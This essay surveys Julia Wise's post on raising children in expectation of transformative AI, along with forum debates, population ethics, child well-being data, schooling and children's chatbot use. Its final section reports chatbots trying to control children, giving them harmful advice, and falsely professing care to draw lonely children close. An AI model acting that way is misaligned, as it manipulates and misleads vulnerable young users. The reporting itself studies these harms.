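# Julia Wise's "Raising Children on the Eve of AI"

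## The essay, its author and the debate it joined, 2022 to early 2024

*Raising Children on the Eve of AI* is a short essay by Julia Wise, a writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. Wise published it in February 2024 on her blog, Otherwise, and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI. Two months earlier, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had written a separate open letter to newborn twins. Wise has children at school, thinks AI will probably upend the world they grow up into, and asks what a parent should do differently as a result.

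Wise calls the present a "twilight world" because things are about to change and she can't tell whether they will get much darker or much brighter. She gives no dates or odds. The families around her still expect their children to do well at school, get into a good college, have a career and have a nice life. To Wise this looks a bit like training a child as a blacksmith or a shoemaker in 1750, when factories were coming. But she adds that a parent who stopped teaching those trades in 1750 would have made a mistake, since factories took a while to replace them, and that many groups in history have felt sure the world was about to end. She doesn't want to be a crackpot whose children can't cope with a fairly normal future.

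Wise had been used to sorting the future into doom and no doom. The historian Ian Morris's case for expecting a wild future and an interview with Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI got her thinking about what kind of transformation might come. She takes from Garfinkel the possibilities that AI will change work and private life as much as the industrial revolution did, that most jobs will disappear, that political conflicts will get worse, and that very capable systems will go wrong in unexpected ways. Her own list of futures includes a normal life with better phones, war, pandemics, mass death, and a post-scarcity utopia in which machines produce so much that nobody needs to work to live well. The LessWrong version of the essay leaves out Morris and Garfinkel. A LessWrong moderator with a three-month-old first child picked the essay for the site's curated posts and remarked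 that how to raise a child in the current world was still a rather open question.

Most of the earlier debate was about whether to have children at all. Wise thinks a short, reasonably happy life is worth starting, but her essay focuses on how to raise children. She keeps her own in ordinary school.

### What the forum expected of AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes work and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI timelines are estimates of when it will arrive, and a "short" timeline puts that within about a decade or two. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Forum users also talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

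AI timelines and AI risk are easy to confuse. Someone can expect transformative AI in eight years and think it will go very well, while someone else expects it in fifty and thinks it will kill everyone. A parent needs estimates of both to judge how much of a child's upbringing will look familiar and whether the child will live to adulthood.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, many people on the forum were already expecting transformative AI sooner than they once had. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts many of them used as a reference point, had moved her median estimate from 2050 to 2040. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had written a short case for timelines under ten years. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, thought AGI all but inevitable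 by 2050 and almost certain to kill everyone. Mowshowitz's own timelines were substantially longer and less confident, and he took seriously the possibility that progress would stall for lack of training data or run into regulation. At the end of 2023, one LessWrong user expected superintelligence within five years at most, while another did not expect it within thirty.

Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, reported that some people had already responded to such estimates by putting parts of normal life on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"? And AI risk*, Salamon tried to find principles for doing this sanely.

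### Children against the work

LessWrong users had argued about parenthood for a decade before AI became the main topic of the debate. *Should you have children?*, a survey of the 26 posts that the forum files under "family planning", dates the oldest to 2010. In the early posts, users asked whether children make their parents happy, or whether the money a child costs would do more good as famine relief. As late as 2018, Jacob Falkovich told readers they had every reason to expect their children's lives to be better than their own.

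In February 2021 Salamon and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, debated on Zoom whether people who care about existential risk should have children. They set out their positions beforehand in *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*. Habryka argued that reducing existential risk takes ambitious, world-scale plans, and that people with children tend to stop attempting such plans and lose the freedom to experiment. Salamon replied that most human activity is "fake", as when a person claims to work on AI risk but is guided from moment to moment by the wish to avoid fear or to feel busy and important. She argued that less fake work gets far better results, and that because the desire for children is very basic in most people, those who follow it have a better chance of doing something real.

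Both of these are guesses about psychology, and a reader promptly asked for data. Commenters listed founders and prize-winning scientists who had children before their greatest successes. But one participant pointed out that about 85% of people have children and around half of the rest are childless against their will, which leaves only some 7% who chose not to have children. Almost any list of successful people will therefore include many parents, so these examples are weak evidence. On the other side, one haphazard set of biographies showed that about 27% of famous scientists had never married, against roughly 15% of the population, but people already obsessed with their work may skip marriage and children. Another commenter suggested comparing parents with people who wanted children and couldn't have them, which would be a cleaner test, but nobody had such a comparison available.

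The most useful remark in the discussion came from a commenter who guessed that three things were true: children usually do take time and attention away from other big projects; whether someone has them is nobody else's business, and pressure against it does harm; and people who dislike that pressure talk themselves into denying that children have this effect. If that's right, Habryka could be correct about the average effect on work without having given anyone a reason to tell a colleague whether to have children.

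### Is there time for a childhood?

Neither opening statement mentioned the child's interests. A user called Yoreth raised them in December 2022, in a thread titled "Is the AI timeline too short to have children?" Yoreth had always wanted children, and had dealt with AI risk by planning for futures without a catastrophe, since those were the ones where planning mattered. This no longer worked now that the age for starting a family and the forecast dates for AI were both getting close. Yoreth asked whether the children would suffer, whether it would be the parent's fault, and how anyone could look at a baby and not already be in mourning. Yoreth also thought that the joy of childhood couldn't be separated from hope for the future, so the happiness of a child with no future might be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning".

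Several people answered that childhood isn't like that. A parent of a toddler remembered being happy about books and games and never thinking about the future. Another user recalled that as a child it was enough for a thing to be fun, and that they only started asking whether it was useful as an adult. These are adults' memories, mostly of happy childhoods, but Yoreth's claim was about what children's joy depends on, and a few clear counterexamples seriously weaken it. The fears about guilt and mourning are harder to answer with such memories, because they are the parent's fears. The usual reply to them was that every parent's child will die eventually, and most parents don't spend the intervening years grieving.

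One commenter broke the fear of suffering into a series of conditions. AGI would have to arrive in the child's lifetime, be unsafe and unfriendly, make the world substantially worse, kill everyone, do so violently, and torture people first. The commenter thought a duty not to have children arose only well into this series, and saw no reason for an AI to use violence or torture. This argument reassures only people who also expect an AI to kill quickly and with indifference.

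Ulisse Mini raised the example of smallpox, asking whether Yoreth would have refused to have children in the centuries when half of them died before adulthood. A reader objected that those deaths were independent of one another, whereas an AI catastrophe would take all the children at once. For a couple with three children who each have a 50% chance of growing up, the chance of losing all three is one in eight if the risks are independent and one in two if a single event decides for everybody. Either way, each child faces the same odds, and the expected number of survivors is one and a half. The difference therefore matters a great deal to parents who want at least one child to survive them, but not at all to a parent asking whether life is fair to a particular child.

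A more practical worry was that the hard part of parenthood comes early, while the rewards grow with time. One answer was that prospective parents should estimate when the rewards will begin to outweigh the hardships and compare that date with their AI timeline. Parents tend to fall into a way of living that they can sustain for one to three years but not forever. Anyone who thought disaster was two years away would have a decent reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant, but that reason mostly disappears if disaster is ten or fifteen years away.

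A contributor from the pessimists' camp made the point about two years. The contributor had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long been among the most pessimistic organisations in the field. The contributor was having a child that year, offered this as proof of sincerity, and was almost offended by the idea that a child's everyday experience counts for less than an adult's.

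Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote that he had no second child because his forecast had moved from a 30% chance by 2040 to more than 70%, and his timeline had shortened further since. He didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone, but he thought much depended on whether a person was working to reduce AI risk and whether a child would get in the way. In his own case, he thought it would. He was applying Habryka's 2021 argument to himself. Two people with very dark expectations made opposite choices, which suggests that the forecast alone doesn't determine whether to have a child.

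### Normal life and the last employable child

Mowshowitz's March 2023 post advised people who had taken such forecasts to heart. Its central claim was that normal life is worth living even if doom is likely and fairly near. He argued this partly on the grounds that there are few good ways to sacrifice much of a normal future for a large gain in the strange ones, because the returns from moving pleasures forward and taking on debt diminish quickly. Even the most extreme timelines he had seen were long enough for the debts to come due. So he told readers to keep building assets and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. He wouldn't hide the danger from his children if they asked, but he saw no use in stressing to them that they might not grow up.

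He answered that it still made sense to have children. He argued that children make the world better even if it then ends, and that he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. He added that children give parents something to protect and take up less working time than people fear, since nobody can do creative work all day. He allowed an exception for a very few people uniquely placed to reduce the risk, but told the reader that "yours is not one of them".

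*Should you have children?* points out a problem with that exception. If enough influence over the outcome can outweigh the case for having a child, then everyone has some threshold, and Mowshowitz didn't say where it lies or how bad a child's prospects would have to be to affect the decision. One commenter raised the possibility that a child might suffer unimaginably. Another would have loved to have children but had decided against it so that they wouldn't die early.

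In December 2023 Yudkowsky asked on Twitter when the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual labour had been born, and suggested 2016 and 2020. The tweet led Martin Kunev to start a LessWrong thread, *Would you have a baby in 2024?* One reply called having a child basically a "freeroll", a gambling term for a bet that can't lose, because the child gets a utopia if AI goes well, and having had the child makes no difference if AI kills everyone quickly. Somebody answered that it makes a difference to parents, who live with the dread, and that dying might matter to the child. The freeroll argument also leaves out outcomes between utopia and quick extinction, such as the unemployment and international conflict Kunev had asked about, which a child can live through.

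The best reply on employment compared Yudkowsky's scenario with disability. A parent already risks having a child who will never do intellectual work, and a parent who would love that child anyway has no new reason to hesitate. Another parent didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, and thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the plausible futures, partly because she wouldn't have a job.

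Others discussed waiting to have children, since superintelligence, if it is close, may soon extend human fertility. The reply was that people should insure against the future in which superintelligence doesn't arrive, because those who waited would then be too old. A long-standing opponent of creating new lives had advised people in 2012 to hold off until humanity understood its situation better, and now, expecting superintelligence within five years, thought there wasn't much longer to wait. A parent expecting a second child in January took the opposite side. Before the first birth, this parent had assumed that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, the parent suddenly felt sure that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. We can't tell from one report how most parents would feel, but for this parent the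 rewards outweighed the burdens much earlier than the 2022 thread had assumed.

Alexander's letter to the twins, *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* (2023), came out the same month. It is mostly comic and tender, and treats the end of the world in 2027 as one worry among many, alongside microplastics. Alexander feels a little guilty about bringing children into a world of hostile nuclear powers. He also notes that about half of all babies in 1800 died before the age of five, so on average only one of the twins would have lived. He writes that the twins will be the family's "ambassadors to the singularity", the moment when technology changes faster than people can follow.

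He is much less cautious than Wise about what parents can still teach. He thinks handing down skills is already somewhat obsolete, since no programmer at Google learned Python from a father, and he tells the twins that it will soon be "completely hopeless" and that they will have to work things out for themselves. He thinks the only thing worth passing on is a technique general enough to produce all other techniques, and he now suspects that his years of writing were a trail of bread crumbs for them to follow.

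## The essay's case for having children, and the objections

Wise is less sure than Alexander about what is coming. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she finds every future except the normal one hard to imagine. Besides war, mass death and utopia, she thinks it possible that AI might incapacitate people without killing them, that people might live as uploads (minds running on computers), or that something might happen that she hasn't thought of. Having a child who will live a normal or rich life needs no special argument. Wise argues the harder case of a child who may die young, but says much less about a child who grows up amid war and chaos.

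Wise's comparison with blacksmiths and shoemakers in 1750 fits slower futures, in which AI spreads about as fast as the industrial revolution did and people entering a trade can still earn a living from it before AI replaces it. The comparison is much less comforting on short timelines, because a decade or two is about the length of a childhood and the change could arrive before the child starts work.

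Failed prophecies also make Wise cautious. They are good evidence against trusting a feeling of certainty, but weaker evidence against any particular forecast, since anyone who told the shoemakers that machines were coming was eventually right.

### A short life or none

The worry about fairness is older than AI. In the 1980s the parents of a friend of Wise's asked their priest whether it was all right to have a child when there might be a nuclear war, and the priest said yes. Wise finds the worry unintuitive, but she takes the thought behind it to be that it's unfair to create lives that will end early and never reach their potential. Her answer goes roughly like this:

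1. If someone will have a reasonably happy life, it is better for them to live and die early than never to be born.
2. Most children are having a pretty good time by about the age of one.
3. The worst that AI will do to them is kill them.
4. So even another 5, 10 or 20 years are very worthwhile for them.

Wise uses the third premise to limit the argument. She sets aside dystopia and torture, says she hasn't properly thought through the population ethics, and tells undecided readers to think about it more. She also reports that her older children, when asked, said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

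The conclusion is about children who already exist. For them, the alternative to ten more years is death now, and hardly anyone doubts that ten happy years are better. A couple deciding whether to conceive is comparing those years with no life at all. That comparison is stranger, and it causes most of the philosophical difficulty.

An early death might also spoil the life before it. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Jacob Nebel (2019) imagines an asteroid that may kill everyone tomorrow, including Ziggy, who has just begun to exist, and Addie, who is twenty. Both would otherwise live happily to eighty. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years. If they're right, a child who gets twenty years before a catastrophe suffers a worse death than one who gets none. But Addie's death is worse mainly by comparison with the sixty years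 she would otherwise have had, and her first twenty years were still good. Leaving her plans unfinished also harms her, but to overturn Wise's conclusion, that harm would have to outweigh two decades of reasonable happiness, which is hard to believe.

### How happy are children?

Wise admits that there isn't good data on children's happiness, perhaps because it's hard to know how meaningful their answers are. She relies instead on the U-shaped curve, the finding that well-being falls until middle age and then recovers, and she puts children at one of the high ends. A LessWrong reader replied with a link to an article that was also published by the World Economic Forum as *The U-shaped happiness curve is wrong* (2022). It describes an analysis of European survey data in which almost half of 30 countries showed no clear U. The disagreement is about whether people get happier in old age, when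 health fails and relatives die, so it doesn't challenge Wise's claim about the young.

Newer research is a stronger objection. In *The declining mental health of the young*, Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025) show that the hump of unhappiness in middle age, the mirror image of the U-shape, has disappeared, although they count more than 600 replications of the U-shape since 2008. In American telephone surveys, they classed people as in despair if their mental health had been "not good" on every one of the past 30 days. Between 2009 and 2023–24, the share in despair rose from 5.6% to 9.3% among women under 25 and from 3.0% to 6.6% among men under 25, while it barely changed among people over 45. Online surveys from 44 countries also found the most distress among the youngest adults.

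Other measures show a similar pattern. Twenge and Blanchflower (2025), in *Declining Life Satisfaction and Happiness Among Young Adults in Six English-speaking Countries*, found that since 2020 life satisfaction has risen with age. *The Global Flourishing Study* found that across 22 countries, flourishing, a broad index of how well life is going, is flat from ages 18 to 49 and then rises.

These findings are about adults. Extending today's curve backwards into childhood, as Wise did with the old one, would wrongly suggest that children are doing badly. When children were surveyed directly for the University of York's *How do children around the world feel about their lives?* (2016), most eight-year-olds in each of the 16 countries were happy with their lives as a whole, and about 6% had low well-being. *The development of subjective well-being across the life span* (Buecker, Luhmann and colleagues,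 2023) pooled studies that had followed a total of 460,902 people over time. Positive feelings declined almost continuously from age nine to 94. Life satisfaction fell by 0.56 standard deviations between nine and sixteen, a little over half the typical spread between people, and then recovered slightly.

*Trajectories of adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) found the same teenage drop in British and German data on 37,076 people aged 10 to 24. The drop was nearly universal and steeper than any decline in adulthood.

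So the early years are good, which suits an argument about short lives. A child who lives only ten years misses the worst of adolescence. One who lives twenty goes through it, but a fall from a high level of well-being needn't end in misery. There is less evidence for children under about eight. According to the OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well‑being* (2026), children can meaningfully rate their satisfaction with life from about ten, while younger ones struggle to judge life as a whole and are better at saying how they feel at the moment. For one-year-olds, Wise has only what any parent can see. These surveys also don't establish the point at which a life becomes worth living, which her first premise needs. Still, "a pretty good time" is a modest claim, and the studies of children support it better than the curve she cited.

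### Better for whom?

Wise wrote that the priest's answer was fortunate for her friend. One reader objected that a person who never exists has no point of view and no fortunes to compare, so Wise should have written that the answer was fortunate for Wise herself. This is an old dispute in population ethics, the study of whether and when it is good to bring new people into existence.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, calculate this total by multiplying the number of people by their average quality of life, so 100 people at level 10 are exactly as good as 200 people at level 5. Having a child whose life holds more good than bad, however short, therefore makes the world better unless it reduces other people's well-being by at least as much. The view also implies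 what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of splendid lives, there is a better world with far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Some defenders accept this conclusion and argue that human intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives Jan Narveson's summary, that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people". On such a view, a couple fails nobody by not having a child, even if the child would have been happy.

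Nebel sets out three answers to the further question of whether existing can be better *for the child* than not existing. Wise gives the symmetric answer, that a good life is better for the person than not existing and a bad life is worse. Her critic holds that neither a good life nor a bad one can be compared with not existing. Nebel explores a third position, that a bad life is worse than not existing, but a good life is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

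If the critic is right, Wise's first premise is false as she words it. But the complaint she was answering fails too, because if existing can't make a child better off, it can't make the child worse off either, and dying at ten is no reason to say that the child would have been better off never living. The parents can no longer claim to have done the child a favour, but they still have permission to have the child, which is all the friend's parents asked the priest for. Nebel's third position leads to the same conclusion about the parents as long as the child's life is good.

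### The chance of a miserable life

Hardly anyone wants to be neutral about creating miserable lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years without any happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong, and person-affecting theorists agree. Most of them therefore accept an asymmetry in which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good.

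It's surprisingly hard to explain why a child's expected misery should count against having the child if expected happiness doesn't count in favour. Nebel explains the difference using conditional desires. Someone who wants to scratch their nose if it itches has a reason to avoid an itch they can't scratch, but no reason to go looking for an itch. Perhaps most of the good things in life are like that, worth having only once a person exists and is mature enough to want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another defence, that a loss matters morally only in a future where the person who bears it exists. The miserable child would exist to suffer the loss, but a happy child who is never conceived would not.

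Under the asymmetry, Wise's case depends heavily on her third premise. Suppose a child has a 95% chance of a life worth +50 and a 5% chance of one worth −100. On the total view, the expected value is 47.5 minus 5, or +42.5, and the chance of misery would have to exceed one in three before the total turned negative. On a strict asymmetry, the 47.5 counts for nothing, leaving −5. Even a small risk of a dystopia then counts against having the child.

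That reasoning can't be right on its own, because it would count against having any child, since every child runs some risk of a terrible life. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill make a similar point by imagining a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life but a few people have a disease that makes life not worth living. The simple asymmetry ranks an empty world above this one. They were writing a textbook on utilitarianism and aren't neutral judges, but few parents would accept that ranking. A moderate asymmetry, which gives happy lives some weight and miserable lives more, avoids it. Even so, Wise's argument doesn't help a parent who gives real weight to the chance of a dystopia, because it assumes there won't be one. This is the most serious gap in her case, and she points it out herself.

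Another reader asked whether there would have been a baby boom in the 1990s if the priests of the 1980s had said no. Wise compares having a child with having none, but a couple who could wait would often have a child later instead, and that child would be a different person, from a different egg and sperm. Even if Wise is right, her argument doesn't settle whether the couple should have a baby now or in five years. The total view would favour whichever child was likely to have the better life. That is a reason to wait if the danger from AI will soon pass, but not if it is growing, because the earlier child would get more good years.

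### Consent, and the survivors of the bomb

One commenter thought it unfair to give birth to anyone, whether the world ends in a year or never, and wished never to have been born. Another granted that birth can't be consensual, but said that much of parenting isn't either and that all a parent can do is apologise. Philosophers have developed this complaint into an argument, which Magnusson (2026) presents in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*. It holds that parents impose serious harm on a child without consent, and lack the usual excuse that the harm prevents a greater one. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient has that excuse, but conceiving a child doesn't save the child from anything.

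David Benatar goes further, arguing that it is always better not to create a person, because every life contains some harm. In his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Either argument would defeat Wise's case, but each would also rule out having a child in the safest decade in history, so neither is really about AI. A bad forecast gives a reader who rejects both arguments no reason to reconsider them. AI can, however, change how much harm a child may face, and on that question Steinbock and McClamrock's *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994) is more useful. Writing about serious disease and disability, they conclude that existence itself can rarely count as an injury to the child, but argue that having children in extremely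 bad conditions may still be wrong because it violates a principle of parental responsibility. On this view, one can criticise a couple who expect such conditions and have a baby anyway, without claiming that the baby would have been better off never existing.

Wise ends with a passage that C. S. Lewis wrote in 1948 about the atomic bomb. Lewis says that if the bomb is coming, people should be working, teaching, listening to music and bathing the children when it comes, and "not huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs". One reader suspected that many of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and their children would find this badly oversimplified or even wrong. The reader accepted that a reasonably happy life is worth having even if it is short, and doubted only that happiness can be safely assumed.

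This criticism is a little unfair to Lewis, who is telling people how to live before a bomb falls and makes no claim about the years after one. But it is a good criticism of Wise, because her own list of futures includes people whom AI incapacitates without killing, and a world with more wars and pandemics. Children could live for a long time in either. The argument from a short happy life doesn't cover them, so a parent who thinks those futures likely has to judge how bad they would be. The reader was only guessing at what survivors would say, though, and people who have been through a catastrophe may well be glad to be alive.

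### Children and work on AI risk

Wise concedes that the Lewis passage doesn't do justice to trying hard to prevent the catastrophe. One reader who didn't expect to influence AI thought the passage basically applied to people in that position. Wise treats whether to have children as a separate question for people whose work might affect the outcome, which Salamon and Habryka debated in 2021.

Wise accepts two opposite answers to whether people should have children if it means giving their work less attention. One is that people are allowed to make big personal decisions as they like. The other is to put the work going well ahead of fulfilment in one's private life. In the version on her blog, *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she says that both seem valid to her. She is skeptical of theories that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive or motivated, so she acknowledges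 that the first choice can take something away from work. Her compromise is to spend a lot of money on childcare.

The essay gives people permission to have children but doesn't explain how to manage. The LessWrong moderator who curated it listed questions that remain open, including how to stay productive and pursue ambitious goals with children, and how to protect a child's state of mind while being honest about extinction. The moderator also hadn't foreseen how heavy it would feel to want a good world for a daughter and be unable to guarantee it.

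Wise's firmest claim is that it would be "corrosive" for a field to treat giving up children as a signal of being a dedicated, high-impact person. She doesn't explain why, but once childlessness counts as evidence of commitment, some people will choose it for the sake of their reputation, and parents will look less serious than they are, whatever the quality of their work.

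## Advice on school, skills and contact with AI, 2024 to 2025

Wise's advice for parents who already have children is modest. Her own children go to ordinary school, and she doubts they would be happier out of it, even if it became clear that school wasn't useful. She bases this on the pandemic, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Other children were at home too, so children lost playgrounds, clubs and most of their friends along with the classroom. Families who homeschool in a normal year don't face that loss.

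In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant" within an otherwise ordinary life. In Aesop's fable, the ant spends the summer storing food while the grasshopper sings, and the grasshopper goes hungry in winter. Wise leans toward the grasshopper in case her children's lives turn out to be short. She wants them to have more hugs, fun and trips, even if they sometimes miss lessons. This does little harm if the future turns out to be normal, since missing a week of lessons won't ruin anybody's career, though leaving school altogether might. One reader thought the advice was about right for analytic people who think about the long term a lot and bad for people who don't, but added that the second group weren't reading it.

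Wise doesn't say much to her children about extinction. One of them became interested in it after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to look out the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, and a bit more about engineered diseases, but the children can't really picture anything worse than the pandemic they lived through. They worry more about climate change and panda habitats, and Wise thinks this is because they hear about those from people outside the family. If she's right, saying little about AI will keep them from worrying about it only until someone else brings it up. One reader preferred to tell children about the dangers, saying that children love scary stories.

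### Skills for the futures in which skills matter

Wise suspects that in many futures nothing parents do to prepare their children will matter, or that what helps will be too weird to predict. So she considers skills only for the futures in which some skills matter and parents can guess which. Even a parent who puts the chance of such a future at 30% should choose skills for it, because the choice makes no difference in the other 70%. But the low chance is a reason to spend less of childhood on preparation and more on enjoying the present.

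Wise's most specific suggestion came from a friend, who thought children shouldn't build their self-image too much around a career, since careers as we know them may not exist. A reader concluded that adults should stop asking children what they want to be when they grow up. Wise hadn't looked into which jobs are hardest to automate, but thought this would be worth doing when a child is old enough to choose one. She guessed that childcare might end up as one of the most human jobs. The other parents she quotes mostly want what parents have always wanted, such as happy, healthy, curious children, though one also wants theirs to be "AI- and tech-native".

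Readers were more willing to recommend particular skills. One planned to teach practical building and repair, because work that needs both brains and dexterity may stay valuable longest. The same reader wanted to leave the children money and social status, because if human labour loses its value, people will no longer be able to rise through effort, and someone will still have to decide who gets scarce goods such as nice beach houses. An inheritance is useful in more futures than a trade is, but it doesn't help parents who have nothing to leave, and it wouldn't survive a change in who is allowed to own things.

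Another reader recommended learning first aid, navigation, carpentry and basic farming, and storing food. They estimated a 30–50% chance of massive job losses, a 3–6% chance of an acute catastrophe that kills millions, and a 0.2–0.5% chance of one that kills billions. The person they were arguing with replied that digital skills may also become more valuable, both at work and in an emergency, and that time is limited. So it isn't obvious that a child today should spend more time on emergency skills than a child did twenty years ago.

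Readers who expected abundance had a different reason for schooling. One cited Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which machines do the work and people study because they like it, and added that ancient philosophers weren't trying to increase grain production either. In such a future, a school that makes children hate learning would do more harm than one that teaches them an obsolete trade.

The best reply to all the bets was that nobody can predict which human skills will be useful in 2040 or 2050. The respondent assumed that people thirty years ago expected machines to take manual jobs before office jobs. Now the advice is the reverse, and the respondent questioned whether it would still be right in ten years. The respondent was happy for children to learn to repair things as a hobby, as long as nobody counted on it for a living.

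Such hobbies are good for children whatever happens to the job market, but many children now practice less with tools than with software. In *Let Your Kids Join a Biker Gang*, Meigs cites a 2025 Harris survey in which more eight- and nine-year-olds had talked to an AI chatbot than had used a sharp knife.

### Ordinary school, a year later

By June 2025, when she wrote "Why We're Still Doing Normal School", Wise found it "pretty absurd" that schools were preparing her children for something like 2019. In her ideal world, they would have an able tutor, plenty of time outdoors and visits to real places. She still kept them in school, for much better reasons than the one from the pandemic.

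Wise's main reason for sending her children to school is that other children are there, even though, as advocates of home education point out, classrooms waste a lot of any given child's time. Her older children mostly want to spend their free time with other children, who are at school all day and often in a programme or camp afterwards. During remote schooling, her first-grader had to draw things she loved and drew her classmates as little heads on a screen.

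The other reasons are about the parents. Wise and her husband, Jeff, don't want to give up jobs they value, and she expects that a good tutor would cost considerably more than any nanny they have hired. She notices that people who write about children's autonomy rarely ask who will leave work to provide it. Temperament matters too, since one of her children dislikes learning with her much more than doing similar work for school.

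These reasons depend on her circumstances. Her local public school suits her children, the eldest was eleven at the time, and she says she would look harder at alternatives if the school were a bad fit. A parent with a flexible job and a child who is miserable at school could accept all her reasons and still choose differently.

Wise also answers the problem of 2040 better than her readers did. If AI does most jobs better than people, she expects the remaining work to be in things like live music and handmade art, where customers want a human, or in childcare, nursing and plumbing, where robots aren't yet good enough. But she doesn't base her children's education on that guess. She lists abilities that would give them a good life even on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They include carrying out projects, writing, handling conflict and one's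 own emotions, telling reliable information from unreliable, making music and games, cooking, sport and gardening. Nearly all of these are worth having even without a job. The list would have been just as good in 1990, which makes it robust, but a parent who already valued these things learns little from it about AI.

LessWrong users review each year's posts after a delay to find the ones that have lasted. According to *voting results for the 2024 review*, 196 of the 4,826 posts from 2024 received at least one review and a positive vote total. The winner was Joe Carlsmith, whose warning about charming AIs Wise quotes in her essay.

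A reviewer of Wise's essay called it insightful and agreed with its direction. The reviewer argued that parents have always traded children's welfare against their capabilities, and that welfare should now count for more because AI will either end the competition for good jobs or shift it to other traits. But the reviewer worried that children might lose the motivation to learn and behave, as many of the youngest Americans reportedly already had. By the reviewer's own account, the evidence for this may be biased, and it implicates short videos rather than forecasts about AI. Still, a child who hears that careers are ending has one less reason to do homework. Wise would presumably reply that children also work for other reasons. Another reader supported that view, arguing that it is good in itself for children to be happy at school and gain a sense of mastery and purpose among their peers.

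### Chatbots as company

Wise knew parents who encouraged their children to play with generative AI to prepare them better. She guessed that the risk of a child "falling in love with the AI or something" was too high to be worth it. Carlsmith had written that AIs could be cool, cutting and intimidating if they wanted, and that sufficiently superintelligent ones would know people better than any friend, parent or therapist. Wise thought it might become impossible in a few years to keep her children away from "this coolest of cool kids", but she didn't plan to speed up their exposure.

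One reader disagreed, citing their eight-year-old, who loved using ChatGPT, including versions set up as a maths tutor, when he was stuck on maths or English. Another reader kept children away from image generators, reasoning that a child who is proud of a drawing gains nothing from a machine that makes one in seconds.

Chatbots became ordinary in about two years. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator in February and March 2026. Of these children, 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, and 8% had used an AI companion, a chatbot marketed as a friend or partner. But half of those who had used assistants had done so for personal or social reasons, so a parent can't avoid the risk Wise describes just by banning companion apps.

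"Personal or social" includes several kinds of use, though. Among children who had used either kind of chatbot, 33% had asked for advice about what to do in a situation, 22% had talked about their feelings or challenges, and 17% had simply chatted. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) describes similarly wide use in Britain, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that only about 9% of users aged 8 to 17 want company.

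One in five of the Australian users reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction with a chatbot. Most commonly, the chatbot had tried to control them in some way, which 13% reported, while 6% had received harmful advice. Most users (85%) said a chatbot had at some point made them feel something positive, and 47% said one had made them feel something negative. The children came from an online panel, not a random sample, and described their own experiences, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

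Evidence on children as young as Wise's is scarcer. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in which children aged six and eight chose, for each of 21 questions, whether to ask a parent in a nearby room or ChatGPT speaking aloud. For questions about other people's looks, silences and motives, they chose ChatGPT more often. The result is striking, but asking a machine a question in a laboratory is not the same as loving it, and some of the children may just have wanted to play with the iPad.

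How a chatbot talks can affect how close children feel to it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In the first, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the second, it gave similar advice but made clear that AI has no feelings. The children more often preferred the first chatbot and rated their emotional closeness to it at 3.62 on a five-point scale, against 2.83 for the second. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the second.

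The young people who preferred the warm chatbot also had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety. They had only read conversations, so the chatbot can't have caused these problems. Lonely children probably find such a chatbot more attractive. This is somewhat reassuring for parents whose children have plenty of friends, and it gives Wise another reason to care about where the other children are.

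It is much less clear whether children then become dependent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses accounts of teenagers' use of chatbot companions and finds that support can grow into attachment, and that the chatbot can replace other people. Such accounts show that this happens, but not how often. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but it did not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. The benefits are also uncertain. According to *What Parents Can See* (2026), researchers have studied them mainly in young adults who used chatbots built for therapy.

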